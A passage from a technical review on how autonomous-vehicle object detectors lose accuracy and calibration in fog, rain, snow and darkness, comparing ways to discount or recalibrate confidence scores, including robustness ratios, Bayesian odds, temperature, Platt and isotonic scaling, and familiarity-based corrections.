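Part of that success depends on having nearly identical images to copy from. When Li and colleagues used the most similar image's results, 24% of the answers were wrong. When they withheld a continuous stretch of the drive, including the neighbouring frames, the error rose to 39%, no better than using the drive's average.

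Verdicts based on single frames are erratic. In three consecutive frames with light fog and slightly reduced light, YOLO11s found two, one and two of the four vehicles, so the verdict went from pass to fail and back. Across many drives, the verdict changed between neighbouring frames in 11% of cases in clear conditions and 17% in fog. With so few vehicles in view, gaining or losing one detection can change the verdict. A boundary averaged over thousands of images is much steadier, but it describes a typical scene rather than the one the car is driving through.

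### How far does simulated weather stand in for real weather?

Simulation lets researchers change the weather while keeping the traffic and the camera the same. It also lets them set the visibility, which real datasets typically don't record. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points out that such datasets therefore cannot show how dense fog must be before perception begins to fail, and it renders fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres instead. Real test sets are also small. Foggy Driving, which Taylor and colleagues mention, has 101 images. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add that fewer people and vehicles are out in fog, which leaves fewer objects to test on.

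Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct check of whether results on artificial corruptions carry over to real weather, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation models, which label every pixel and draw no boxes, on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on real bad-weather images from ACDC. They calculated the correlation between the models' results on the two sets, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

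| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis and cites it as a reason to use artificial corruptions instead of collecting real images. This seems unjustified for fog and night, where the correlations are weak.

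A high correlation would show that models which do well on artificial snow also tend to do well on real snow. That helps when choosing between models, but it isn't enough for a vehicle, because correlation doesn't measure how much performance a detector loses in real snow. If every model lost 10% in artificial snow and 50% in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. Artificial frost also predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, so some of the agreement probably reflects the general quality of the models and not the realism of the artificial weather.

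The evidence for detectors is thinner. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime images from BDD100K and found that it kept 99% of its AP in real rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. They warn that the weather in these images is often mild, and that "rainy" frequently means only a wet road. Adding the repainted images to the training data improved all of these results and those on artificial corruptions. They take this as a sign that robustness to artificial corruptions is connected to robustness in real conditions. However, AP rose by 41% on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and by only about 1% in real rain, 3% in real snow and 5% in real night images.

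Simulated fog, for example, can be unrealistic. The benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich overlays a random cloud pattern regardless of distance, which may explain the weak correlation with real fog. Simulators based on the Koschmieder model use distance, but Mohamed and Huang found that many of them take it from laser scans with a limited range. Beyond that range, where real fog is thickest, the scene can stay clear. Some simulators also tint the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang's own simulator corrects both faults, and people preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons.

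Artificial weather that looks realistic to people may not affect a detector the way real weather does. Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on their artificial fog and then on real fog. With the usual learning rate, these detectors did worse than ones trained only on real fog, apparently because they retained what they had learned from the artificial fog. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did better, but by at most 0.012 mAP.

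The strength settings of different simulators are not comparable either. The densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, a rendered dataset that Michaelis and colleagues used, leaves an object 100 metres away with 14% of its contrast. In Li and colleagues' images, fog at half strength leaves only 5%. Khandal and Vidyarthi's "high" fog is a blur and has no density. A score for "heavy fog" therefore applies only to the simulator that produced the fog.

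*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should check that simulated rain resembles real rain and that perception responds to both in the same way, because the intensity set on the equipment is not enough to make a test credible. A simulation could pass the first check and fail the second, for example if its drops had realistic sizes but the detector lost 10% of its detections in simulated rain and 30% in real rain. Panwar and colleagues likewise advise validating any result from FogDrive, their simulated dataset, on real measurements before applying it to real fog. Li and colleagues have not yet validated capability boundaries in this way, and they leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

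## Can an offline robustness score be converted into a discount on confidence?

A robustness score alone can't be converted into a correct discount on confidence. The discount on a box has to reflect how often boxes with that confidence are wrong, but much of the performance loss behind a robustness score can come from objects the detector misses, which have no box to discount. A robustness score can still serve as a cautious guess at the discount when no labelled data is available, or as a warning about the scene as a whole.

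### Three simple rules

Khandal and Vidyarthi gave no formula, though they considered whether some classes should get lower confidence scores in weather that makes them hard to classify. An obvious starting point is the robustness ratio R, the share of its clear-weather mAP that a detector keeps in a given condition. Three simple rules use R to turn a score s into a discounted score s′:

- Multiply: s′ = R·s
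- Subtract a penalty: s′ = s − (1 − R), or 0 if that is negative
- Soften: logit(s′) = R·logit(s), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Softening pulls every score towards 0.5, so it lowers high scores and raises low ones. With R at 0.5, the rules give these results for the street scene:

| Box on | Original | Multiply | Subtract | Soften |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in front | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
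| Parked car | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrian | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Litter bin | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reflection | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cyclist | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.27 |

At an acceptance threshold of 0.25, the vehicle keeps two of the six boxes after multiplying, one after subtracting and all six after softening. All three rules use the same robustness ratio, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the measurement.

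Using a separate ratio for each class can make things worse. In Khandal and Vidyarthi's tests, AP for cyclists was 0.81 in light artificial fog and 0.14 in heavy fog, a ratio of 0.17. Multiplying cyclist confidence scores by 0.17 would put even a score of 1 below the threshold, so the vehicle would ignore every cyclist in heavy fog.

### What a correct discount must be

A correct discount turns the score into the probability p that a box is real, given its score and the weather. This is easiest to work out in odds, meaning the number of real boxes divided by the number of false ones. For boxes that score s in weather w, Bayes' theorem gives

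p / (1 − p) = [f(s | real, w) / f(s | false, w)] × [N(real, w) / N(false, w)].

Here f(s | real, w) is the share of real boxes in that weather that score about s, and f(s | false, w) is the same share for false boxes. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score indicates a real object. N is the number of real or false boxes the detector outputs in that weather, so the last bracket is the overall ratio of real to false boxes.

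Suppose a detector in clear weather outputs 460 boxes scoring about 0.87, of which 400 are real, and 1,000 boxes scoring about 0.10, of which 100 are real. It is well calibrated at both scores. Of the 500 real boxes, 80% score 0.87, and of the 960 false ones, 6.25% do, so the likelihood ratio at 0.87 is 12.8. The ratio of real to false boxes is 500/960, or 0.52. Multiplying the two ratios gives the odds that a box scoring 0.87 is real, which are 6.67, or a probability of 0.87.

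Weather can change both factors. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) derives a general correction of this kind for any number of classes. For real and false boxes, it multiplies the clear-weather odds by the change in the likelihood ratio and by the change in the ratio of real to false boxes. The multiplier on the score is then p/s.

mAP determines neither factor. If fog makes the detector output another 10,000 false boxes that all score below the real ones, the ratio of real to false boxes collapses while mAP stays the same. The likelihood ratio at a given score is just as free to move. A detector could inflate all its scores in fog without changing their order, and it would then need a large discount even though its mAP, and so its robustness ratio, had not moved.

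Real detectors with the same AP can also differ in calibration. In tests by Popordanoska and colleagues, FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized objects than another detector with exactly the same AP on them.

### Two fogs with the same scores

Now the same detector enters fog and outputs 138 boxes scoring about 0.87 and 846 scoring about 0.10. The table shows two possibilities for how many are real.

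| | Boxes | Real in case A | Real in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score about 0.87 | 138 | 120 (87%) | 83 (60%) |
| Score about 0.10 | 846 | 85 (10%) | 21 (2.5%) |

In case A the detector outputs far fewer boxes around real objects than in clear weather, but the scores are still right, so the correct multiplier is 1.0 for both groups. In case B the correct multiplier is 0.69 for the high-scoring boxes and 0.25 for the low-scoring ones.

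If the maker's fog tests gave a robustness ratio of 0.3, multiplying 0.87 by that ratio gives 0.26, which is much too low in both cases. The vehicle cannot determine the right multiplier from the scores, because the box counts are 138 and 846 in both cases.

Case B also shows why a constant multiplier on confidence fails even under a simple weather shift. Fog changes only the ratio of real to false boxes, from 0.52 to 0.12, and leaves the likelihood ratio at 12.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the standard correction for such a change, which here multiplies the odds that each box is real by about 0.23. This reduces low scores by a larger percentage than high ones, so no single multiplier on the scores can reproduce it.

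A maker with labelled images of both fogs could tell the cases apart, but could also use those labels to measure directly whether 87% or 60% of the boxes scoring 0.87 are real. The discount is meant to estimate that percentage, so the maker would not need mAP.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

The two fogs are an instance of a general result. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the new inputs is not enough to identify a classifier's accuracy on those inputs. This also requires an assumption that determines how the labels depend on the new inputs. The result carries over to detections because whether a box is real is also a yes-or-no label.

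Garg and colleagues' example uses two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs with each label look the same as before. They take two classes whose inputs follow bell curves and change the proportions in which the curves are mixed. Both assumptions fit the new inputs perfectly, but they imply different error rates for any classifier. If the score is the input, case A is covariate shift and case B is label shift.

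So any estimate for fog depends on an assumption about how fog changes the data. Tasche mentions a rule of thumb, which is to assume covariate shift if the inputs cause the label and label shift if the label causes the inputs. A pedestrian causes the pixels in the image, which points to label shift, but label shift also requires pedestrians to look the same in fog as in clear air, and they don't.

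*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers the more realistic case where the population and the quality of the data change together, and notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about the source of the change. Both change on foggy roads, where fewer people are out and they appear less clearly on camera.

Recent theory has not removed the obstacle. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the estimation problem ill-posed when the new distribution can differ arbitrarily from the old one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility. Without labels from the new conditions or any restriction on the shift, no method that outputs a set of possible classes can guarantee that the set contains the true class at the promised rate for every class.

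Real fog is not an arbitrary shift, however, and an assumption can be good enough in practice. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), sets a cut-off so that the share of ordinary images scoring below it equals the error rate on those images. The share of new images scoring below the same cut-off is then the estimate of the new error rate. On natural variants of ImageNet, ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On images with unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, such as new breeds, ATC's estimates were off by an average of between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

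ATC would still give the same estimate for both fogs because it uses only the confidence scores. Finding the correct estimate for fog requires labeling some foggy images.

### Robustness and calibration rank detectors differently

In the results of Mahin and colleagues, detectors that keep more of their mAP in adverse conditions do not tend to have more reliable confidence scores. A robustness score could set the discount only if they did. The table lists each detector's calibration error, averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, and its Weather Robustness Index (WRI), the average share of clear-weather mAP50 that it keeps.

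| Detector | WRI | Rank | Average ECE in bad weather | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.80 | 1 | 0.255 | 4 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.75 | 2 | 0.015 | 2 |
| YOLO11m | 0.75 | 3 | 0.016 | 3 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.73 | 4 | 0.014 | 1 |
| DETR | 0.69 | 5 | 0.55 | 5 |

Faster R-CNN has the best WRI, so a rule that discounts confidence by WRI would reduce its scores the least, even though its calibration error is 16 to 18 times that of the YOLO models.

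Part of that gap may come from the unknown score floor. The average calibration error could give a fairer comparison because it weights every bin equally. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, this keeps numerous low-confidence detections from dominating the result.

Comparing each detector with itself across conditions reduces the problem, because its settings presumably stay the same. Faster R-CNN lost no mAP50 in fog, so a discount based on its robustness ratio would be zero, but its ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.24. YOLOv8m lost 53% of its mAP50 at night, but its ECE fell slightly.

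The figures for single classes come closer to the two fogs. The next table compares the shares of AP and precision that a detector kept, again relative to clear weather.

| Detector | Class and condition | AP kept | Precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Cars in snow | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cars at night | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| YOLO11m | Cars at night | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| YOLO11m | Pedestrians at night | 0.65 | 0.98 |

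If the scores of the accepted boxes stayed at the same level, the last column would be the correct average multiplier. The AP ratio would then be a good estimate of that multiplier for YOLO11m's cars at night. For its pedestrians, multiplying by the AP ratio would cut scores by a third when they needed almost no cut, much as in case A. For Faster R-CNN's cars in snow, it would leave scores unchanged even though many more of the boxes were wrong. At night the two detectors kept nearly the same share of their AP for cars, but one kept more than twice the share of its precision that the other did.

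These comparisons are rough because the datasets differ and Mahin and colleagues don't state the threshold behind their precision figures or how the scores changed. Even so, the AP ratio would have to be a far better guide than this to justify using it without labelled boxes.

The correct multiplier can even be above 1. Taylor and colleagues found that some boxes had probabilities that were too low in real fog, and the correct multiplier for those boxes was about 1.9. A detector that loses mAP in fog has a robustness ratio below 1, so multiplying by it would have lowered those probabilities further.

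### The case for discounting as a cautious prior

A maker may have no labelled images for some kinds of weather. Leaving the scores unchanged is also an assumption, because it treats every fog as case A. If scores in unfamiliar conditions are more often too high than too low, some discount is a better guess than none.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence tend to overestimate a detector's performance under distribution shift. The size of the overestimate is closely related to the difference between the predicted and true mix of labels. The paper studies radar, but averaging a camera detector's scores works in the same way.

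Mahin and colleagues' results for DETR also give the idea some support. Its mAP50 dropped by 3% in fog, 24% in snow, 35% in rain and 63% at night, and its calibration error rose in the same order. The maker could therefore have used a robustness score to identify which conditions deserve more caution. The score would have been a poor guide to how much more, since the calibration error rose only from 0.53 in fog to 0.58 at night. A ratio to clear-weather performance also cannot correct the error already present in clear weather, which was 0.44 for DETR. For the other four detectors, the mAP50 drops and calibration errors did not follow the same order.

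A cautious discount also has to do something sensible with the confidence it removes. Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with unreliable sources, assigns it to "don't know". Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, apply the method to medical scans. The theory represents evidence as a unit of belief, part of which can remain uncommitted. If β is the degree of belief that a source is reliable, discounting replaces its evidence m by

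β·m + (1 − β)·m?,

where m? stands for total ignorance. The reasoning is that a reliable source deserves to be believed and an unreliable one says nothing either way.

With β at 0.3, a box scoring 0.87 gets a belief of 0.26 that it is real and 0.04 that it is false, with the remaining 0.70 uncommitted. The probability that it is real could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.96, a range that includes the correct probabilities for both fogs, 0.87 and 0.60. Multiplying the score by β also gives 0.26, but using that as the probability in effect assigns the uncommitted 0.70 to "no object".

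If the vehicle needs a single number, it can fill the uncommitted part with a base rate a, the probability that a box is real before considering its score:

s′ = β·s + (1 − β)·a.

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes this kind of discounting in subjective logic, where every opinion includes a base rate. If the base rate is 0.1, meaning one box in ten is real, a score of 0.87 falls to 0.33 and a score of 0.05 rises to 0.085. Multiplying the score by R is the same as setting the base rate to zero, which assumes that there is nothing on the road whenever fog makes the detector unreliable.

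The robustness ratio should not simply replace β either. In case A, the detector lost most of its real boxes, but the scores of the remaining boxes were entirely reliable. Huang and colleagues learn their reliability coefficients from labelled scans. They also list expert knowledge as one source of coefficients, which a maker without labels would have to use.

Their method, contextual discounting, uses a separate coefficient for each possible truth. They illustrate it with a cardiologist who is fully reliable when the patient has a heart disease but only 60% reliable when the patient has a lung disease. Discounting the cardiologist's opinion makes lung disease more plausible, because the cardiologist is more likely to misdiagnose it.

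A detector in fog may resemble the cardiologist and be fairly reliable when the road is empty but unreliable when someone is there. The cyclist's box has a score of 0.12. If β is 0.3 when there is a cyclist and 1 when there is not, the plausibility of a cyclist rises to 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.74, while the plausibility of no cyclist stays at 0.88. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives the cyclist a probability of 0.46.

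A discount that models missed objects can therefore raise a score, as Taylor and colleagues' fog data would require. But the same calculation gives 0.42 to a box that scores only 0.01, and a detector outputs many such boxes. Because the calculation ignores the base rate, a vehicle that applied its usual acceptance threshold to the results would get many false alarms.

### Discounting the scene instead of the box

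A robustness score is easier to defend when applied to the whole scene, because it measures performance over many objects, including those for which the detector produced no box. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for mapping capability boundaries.

Their boundary gives two numbers that could inform such a statement. The performance margin is the predicted F1 minus the required 0.65. The distance is the smallest change in the weather settings that would bring the predicted F1 down to 0.65. A detector with a predicted F1 of 0.68 has a margin of only 0.03, but if its performance changes slowly with the weather, the fog may have to thicken a lot before the predicted F1 falls below 0.65.

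If a detector finds a share r of the objects in some condition (its recall), it misses (1 − r)/r objects for each one it finds. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, YOLO11m's recall for pedestrians was 0.55 in clear weather and 0.36 at night, so for each pedestrian it found, it missed about 0.8 in clear weather and 1.8 at night. Multiplying a confidence score by a discount cannot express these misses. The formula predicts no missed pedestrians when the detector finds none, so the vehicle would also need to know how many people are usually on that kind of street.

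The same information can be used to decide how much to trust one sensor over another. In tests of an autonomous ground vehicle, *All Weather Perception* (2016) found that the camera was the sensor most sensitive to darkness and glare, but was more robust than the laser scanner to rain and snow. The paper suggests weighting sensors by the current weather, provided that the maker has accurately characterised each one in those conditions.

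A single weight is too coarse for individual objects, though. *RAF* (2026), a method for combining camera, laser and radar data, estimates reliability separately for different parts of the image because weather degrades some parts more than others. A fog weight of 0.3 may be reasonable for the camera as a whole but far too low for the car in front.

A vehicle also has to recognise the condition before it can look up the corresponding number. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a model wrapper that does this using measured quality factors, such as rain sensor output. The wrapper also checks, for example by GPS position, whether the vehicle is still in the area the model was designed for.

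Each version of the discount depends on different assumptions:

| Version | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the robustness ratio | At every score, the share of real boxes falls in the same proportion as mAP |
| Subtract a penalty | The share of real boxes falls by the same number of points at every score |
| Soften by condition | High scores are too high and low scores are too low |
| Correct only for the ratio of real to false boxes | Real and false boxes each score as they do in clear weather, and the new ratio is known |
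| Move belief to "don't know" | Someone can judge how reliable the detector is in this weather, and the vehicle can act on a range |
| Fill the unknown part with a base rate | The base rate suits the current road and weather |
| Warn about the scene | The vehicle recognises the condition, and the test resembles it |

Every version that uses a robustness measurement also needs that measurement to come from the detector in the vehicle. Li and colleagues tried boundaries borrowed from other detectors and found them wrong about a third of the time, which rules out a standard fog discount for all detectors.

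## Which methods adjust confidence to the conditions, and how well do they work?

Simple corrections that ignore the weather have produced most of the measured improvement in detectors' confidence scores. Making the correction depend on the conditions has added little in simulated fog and snow, and has sometimes made the scores worse. Weighting several sensors by their reliability improves detection more, but researchers haven't checked in their studies of this method whether the resulting scores are accurate.

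### One correction for all conditions

Post-hoc calibration leaves the detector unchanged and passes each score through a function fitted on labelled images. Three functions are common, where σ is the inverse of the logit:

- Temperature scaling: s′ = σ(logit(s) / T)
- Platt scaling: s′ = σ(a·logit(s) + b), with a at least 0
- Isotonic regression: s′ = g(s), where g is the step function that never decreases and best fits the labels

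Temperature scaling is the softening rule with T = 1/R, except that T comes from labelled boxes rather than a robustness score. Both raise scores below 0.5 whenever they lower high ones. Platt scaling can avoid this: with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 0.92 falls to 0.56 while a score of 0.12 stays the same. With a = 1, Platt scaling multiplies the odds of every box by e^b, so a b of about −1.5 gives the correction needed in case B of the two fogs.

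Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a less reliable box. Suppose four equally large groups of boxes, in order of rising score, have precisions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average, 0.35. Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature or Platt scaling, so it needs more data. In a supplement by Beemelmanns and colleagues, temperature scaling had one parameter, Platt scaling two and isotonic regression 330, or 1,364 when fitted separately for each of ten classes.

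Kuzucu and colleagues adapted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to detectors. They fit one function per class and first remove low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise dominate the fit. The table gives the location-aware error LaECE₀, on a scale of 0 to 100, for detectors trained on Cityscapes (first three rows) and COCO (last two):

| Test images | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
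| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes with artificial corruptions | 21.4 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| COCO | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Obj45K, photographs from another source | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 |

Isotonic regression fitted only on clear images reduced the error in rendered fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the error it removed was already present in clear weather. The fog had added none on this measure, since the uncorrected error was slightly lower in fog than in clear air. When other corruptions degraded the images, the correction left almost twice as much error as on clean ones, and on Obj45K it made the scores slightly worse.

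The correction also improved averages much more than individual scores. In fog, the average gap between a box's score and its IoU fell only from 22.3 to 21.2 points. The overall detection error, which includes missed objects, stayed at about 69, compared with 57 in clear air.

Later results on three-dimensional detectors are more encouraging. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on clean scenes and tested them on simulated corruptions, and the table gives the average D-ECE:

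| Correction | Camera, one fit for all classes | Camera, one fit per class | Laser, one fit for all classes | Laser, one fit per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature | 12.3 | 10.3 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt | 12.1 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic | 12.0 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 7.1 |

Under corruption, the camera corrections shared by all classes lose quality and end up close to the uncalibrated detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues report this decline for the methods as a whole, but the class-specific Platt and isotonic fits still removed 39–69% of the error. Part of their advantage comes from the measure, which averages the error over classes and so favors a separate fit for each. However, a vehicle that treats pedestrians and trucks differently needs good scores within each class anyway.

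A poorly fitted correction can make confidence less accurate. In *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) applied temperature scaling to a detector trained on Cityscapes. D-ECE fell from 19.5 to 14.6 in rendered fog but rose from 11.7 to 24.5 on daylight images from BDD100K. The rise is surprising because they had fitted the temperature on BDD100K images, and they don't explain it. Kuzucu and colleagues show that fitting on the wrong images can also make detection worse, because the acceptance threshold comes from the same images. When they fitted temperature scaling and the thresholds on another dataset, the COCO detector's overall error rose from 57.3 to 61.5.

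Using any of the three functions in unfamiliar weather is justified only if a given score still means what it did in the images used to fit them. This is true in case A of the two fogs, where the detector loses objects but its remaining scores stay correct. Deshmukh and colleagues also note that temperature scaling assumes validation data from the same distribution, and that recalibrating for a new distribution is difficult without labels from it.

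*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tries to relax this requirement by choosing the temperature from a score's rank instead of its value. If fog lowered every score but kept the order, each box would keep its rank and its temperature. The paper calls preserved order a mild assumption that most shifts satisfy, but it is doubtful in fog, which obscures a distant pedestrian more than a litter bin beside the car. Even preserved order isn't enough, because the two fogs have identical scores, and therefore identical ranks, but need different corrections.

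### Building calibration into training

A maker can also try to produce a well-calibrated detector in the first place by adding a penalty to its training. Munir and colleagues' penalty rewards correct boxes with scores of at least 0.5 and wrong boxes with lower scores. If G boxes in a training batch are on the appropriate side of 0.5 and B boxes are not, the penalty is

L = ln(1 + B/G).

L is 0.29 with 15 boxes on the appropriate side and 5 on the other, and it reaches zero when B does. Training needs a smooth function, so the actual penalty replaces the counts with sums that depend on the scores. The penalty doesn't account for missed objects.

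Minimizing the penalty does not by itself produce calibrated scores. If the detector cannot distinguish between the boxes in a group, and 70% of them are correct, a calibrated detector would score each one 0.7. But the published formulas, applied to this group alone, give the smallest penalty when the scores are all 0 or all 1. The penalty can still help because the detector's ordinary training objective discourages these extremes.

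In Munir and colleagues' tests, the training penalty lowered D-ECE from 13.8 to 9.9 on Cityscapes, from 19.5 to 12.5 in rendered fog and from 11.7 to 10.6 on BDD100K. These results don't show whether the penalty works better than a correction fitted after training, because the baseline detector was poorly trained and the correction's temperature came from another dataset. Kuzucu and colleagues later criticised both faults.

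When Kuzucu and colleagues trained the detectors properly and fitted the corrections on suitable images, the order reversed. In rendered fog, the three training-time methods they tested had LaECE₀ values of 20.0, 24.4 and 24.7, all worse than the uncalibrated detector's 18.5. Isotonic regression reached 10.0. LaECE₀ may put Munir and colleagues' penalty at a disadvantage because it measures how closely scores match IoU, which the penalty was not designed to improve. But on D-ECE, the measure Munir and colleagues chose, the penalty only reduced the error on COCO from 12.8 to 9.8, while isotonic regression reduced it to 1.3.

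Beemelmanns and colleagues also found little benefit in 3D detection, where two training-time methods raised the camera detector's D-ECE on clean data from 8.6 to 9.3 and 9.6. One of the methods relies on IoU, which is a poor training signal for small objects in 3D because it is often zero even when the predicted box is close.

Post-hoc methods therefore have the better record, and they are easier to repeat when the maker changes the detector. Training a detector with a confidence penalty is justified for fog that was absent from its training images only if the lower confidence learned from clear images carries over to objects that appear less distinct, and nothing in the penalty ensures that it will.

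### A separate correction for each kind of weather

If fog, rain and darkness affect the scores differently, the obvious remedy is to fit Platt scaling once per condition:

s′ = σ(a_w·logit(s) + b_w),

where w is the current weather. A single fit on mixed weather can't achieve the same. If a maker fitted one correction to the clear-weather boxes and those of case B together, every box scoring about 0.87 would get 0.81, which is too low for clear air (0.87) and much too high for the fog (0.60).

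Separate fits need far more labels. To measure a precision near 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 boxes. With ten classes and five conditions, separate Platt fits have 100 parameters, and each class needs enough boxes in each condition. Mahin and colleagues' fog images contained only 23 buses. A maker could reduce the demand by keeping each class's clear-weather fit and adding one shift per condition that all classes share:

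s′ = σ(a_c·logit(s) + b_c + b_w).

This has 24 parameters instead of 100, but it assumes that fog changes the odds by the same factor for buses as for pedestrians. That assumption could be wrong, since YOLO11m's precision at night fell for cars but held steady for pedestrians.

The vehicle must also identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. When the condition is uncertain, the vehicle can average the corrected scores, weighted by the probability of each condition. Suppose a raw score of 0.87 is corrected to 0.60 in fog and stays at 0.87 in clear air. If the probability of fog is 0.7 and of clear air 0.3, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.68. This is right only if the weather probabilities are also well calibrated.

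There is little evidence on correcting detector scores separately for each condition. Taylor and colleagues fit a separate acceptance threshold for each condition as a baseline, but fit their score correction only once, on BDD100K, without weather labels.

Where labelled fog images don't exist, a maker can create them by degrading labelled clear ones. The original labels still apply because the objects are in the same places. Munir and colleagues mention that Tomani and colleagues (2021) transform the validation images before fitting a post-hoc correction, to improve it under shift. With artificial fog, the correction depends on the fog affecting scores in the same way as real fog. The weak correlation (0.35) that Agnihotri and colleagues found between results in artificial and real fog is a reason to doubt that it does. Testing on a small set of labelled real fog images, kept out of the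 fitting, would at least show whether the correction moves scores in the right direction.

Methods that fit a separate correction for each weather condition have none for weather missing from the fitting data. Using the fog correction in a sandstorm, for example, means guessing that sand affects confidence scores the same way fog does.

### Corrections that depend on how familiar an object looks

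Query2Uncertainty, by Beemelmanns and colleagues, adjusts each detection's confidence score according to how closely the object resembles those the detector saw in training. It doesn't need to identify the weather, so in principle it can respond to conditions that nobody foresaw.

The method applies to detectors in the DETR family, which represent each possible object as a query, a list of 256 numbers that the network refines until it can read a class and a box from it. It works as follows:

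1. After training the detector, the researchers run it on the training scenes again and save the final queries that match real objects.
2. For each class, they train a normalizing flow on the saved queries. A flow is a network that reshapes a complicated cloud of points into a simple bell curve by reversible steps, so it can calculate how densely the training queries fill the region around any new one.
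3. On the road, the flows give each new query a density. The method converts its logarithm to a value d between 0 and 1, where low values mean unfamiliar.
4. It compares d with the mean μ and standard deviation v on a separate set of ordinary scenes: k = (d − μ)/v. A k of −2 means that the object looks much less familiar than usual.
5. It uses k to change the temperature for that box:

T(k) = T × [1 + γ·tanh(c·k)], with s′ = σ(logit(s) / T(k)).

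The researchers fit T and the sensitivity c on the ordinary scenes. They set γ to 0.2, which keeps the temperature within 20% of T because tanh lies between −1 and 1.

That limit prevents excessive corrections, but it also rules out strong ones. If T is 1.5, ordinary temperature scaling turns a score of 0.87 into 0.78, and familiarity can move the result only between 0.74 and 0.83, which is not low enough to reach the 0.60 that case B requires. Doubling γ to 0.4 barely helped in the tests, lowering the laser detector's D-ECE under corruption from 13.0 to 12.7.

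A similar adjustment changes both a and b in Platt scaling. The isotonic version combines the score and k into one number, w₁·s + w₂·k + w₃, then fits the step function to that number. It has no limit of this kind.

Averaged over all corruptions, using familiarity improved every correction, but usually only slightly. With a separate fit for each class, it lowered the camera detector's D-ECE from 10.3 to 9.7 for temperature scaling, from 8.0 to 7.8 for Platt scaling and from 7.4 to 7.2 for isotonic regression. By comparison, replacing a single isotonic fit with one per class had lowered D-ECE by 4.5 points.

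The breakdown by corruption in the supplement is less favourable. The table gives the camera detector's D-ECE without and with the familiarity signal:

| Corruption | Platt | Platt with familiarity | Isotonic | Isotonic with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8.18 | 8.22 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Fog | 6.56 | 7.04 | 5.95 | 6.85 |
| Motion blur | 6.78 | 6.83 | 6.27 | 6.74 |
| Brightness | 9.55 | 9.78 | 9.14 | 8.71 |
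| Darkness | 8.89 | 6.97 | 8.39 | 6.50 |

With Platt scaling, familiarity made the scores worse under four of the five corruptions. The average improved only because of the large gain in darkness. Without darkness, familiarity would raise the average error from 7.8 to 8.0 for Platt scaling and from 7.2 to 7.4 for isotonic regression.

The laser detector shows a similar pattern in fog and snow:

| Corruption | Platt | Platt with familiarity | Isotonic | Isotonic with familiarity |
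|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.22 | 7.40 | 7.36 | 8.99 |
| Fog | 6.49 | 6.30 | 6.36 | 7.04 |

Across both detectors, familiarity improved these two corrections in only two of the eight fog and snow comparisons. It did better when some laser beams were missing and when the sensor data were misaligned.

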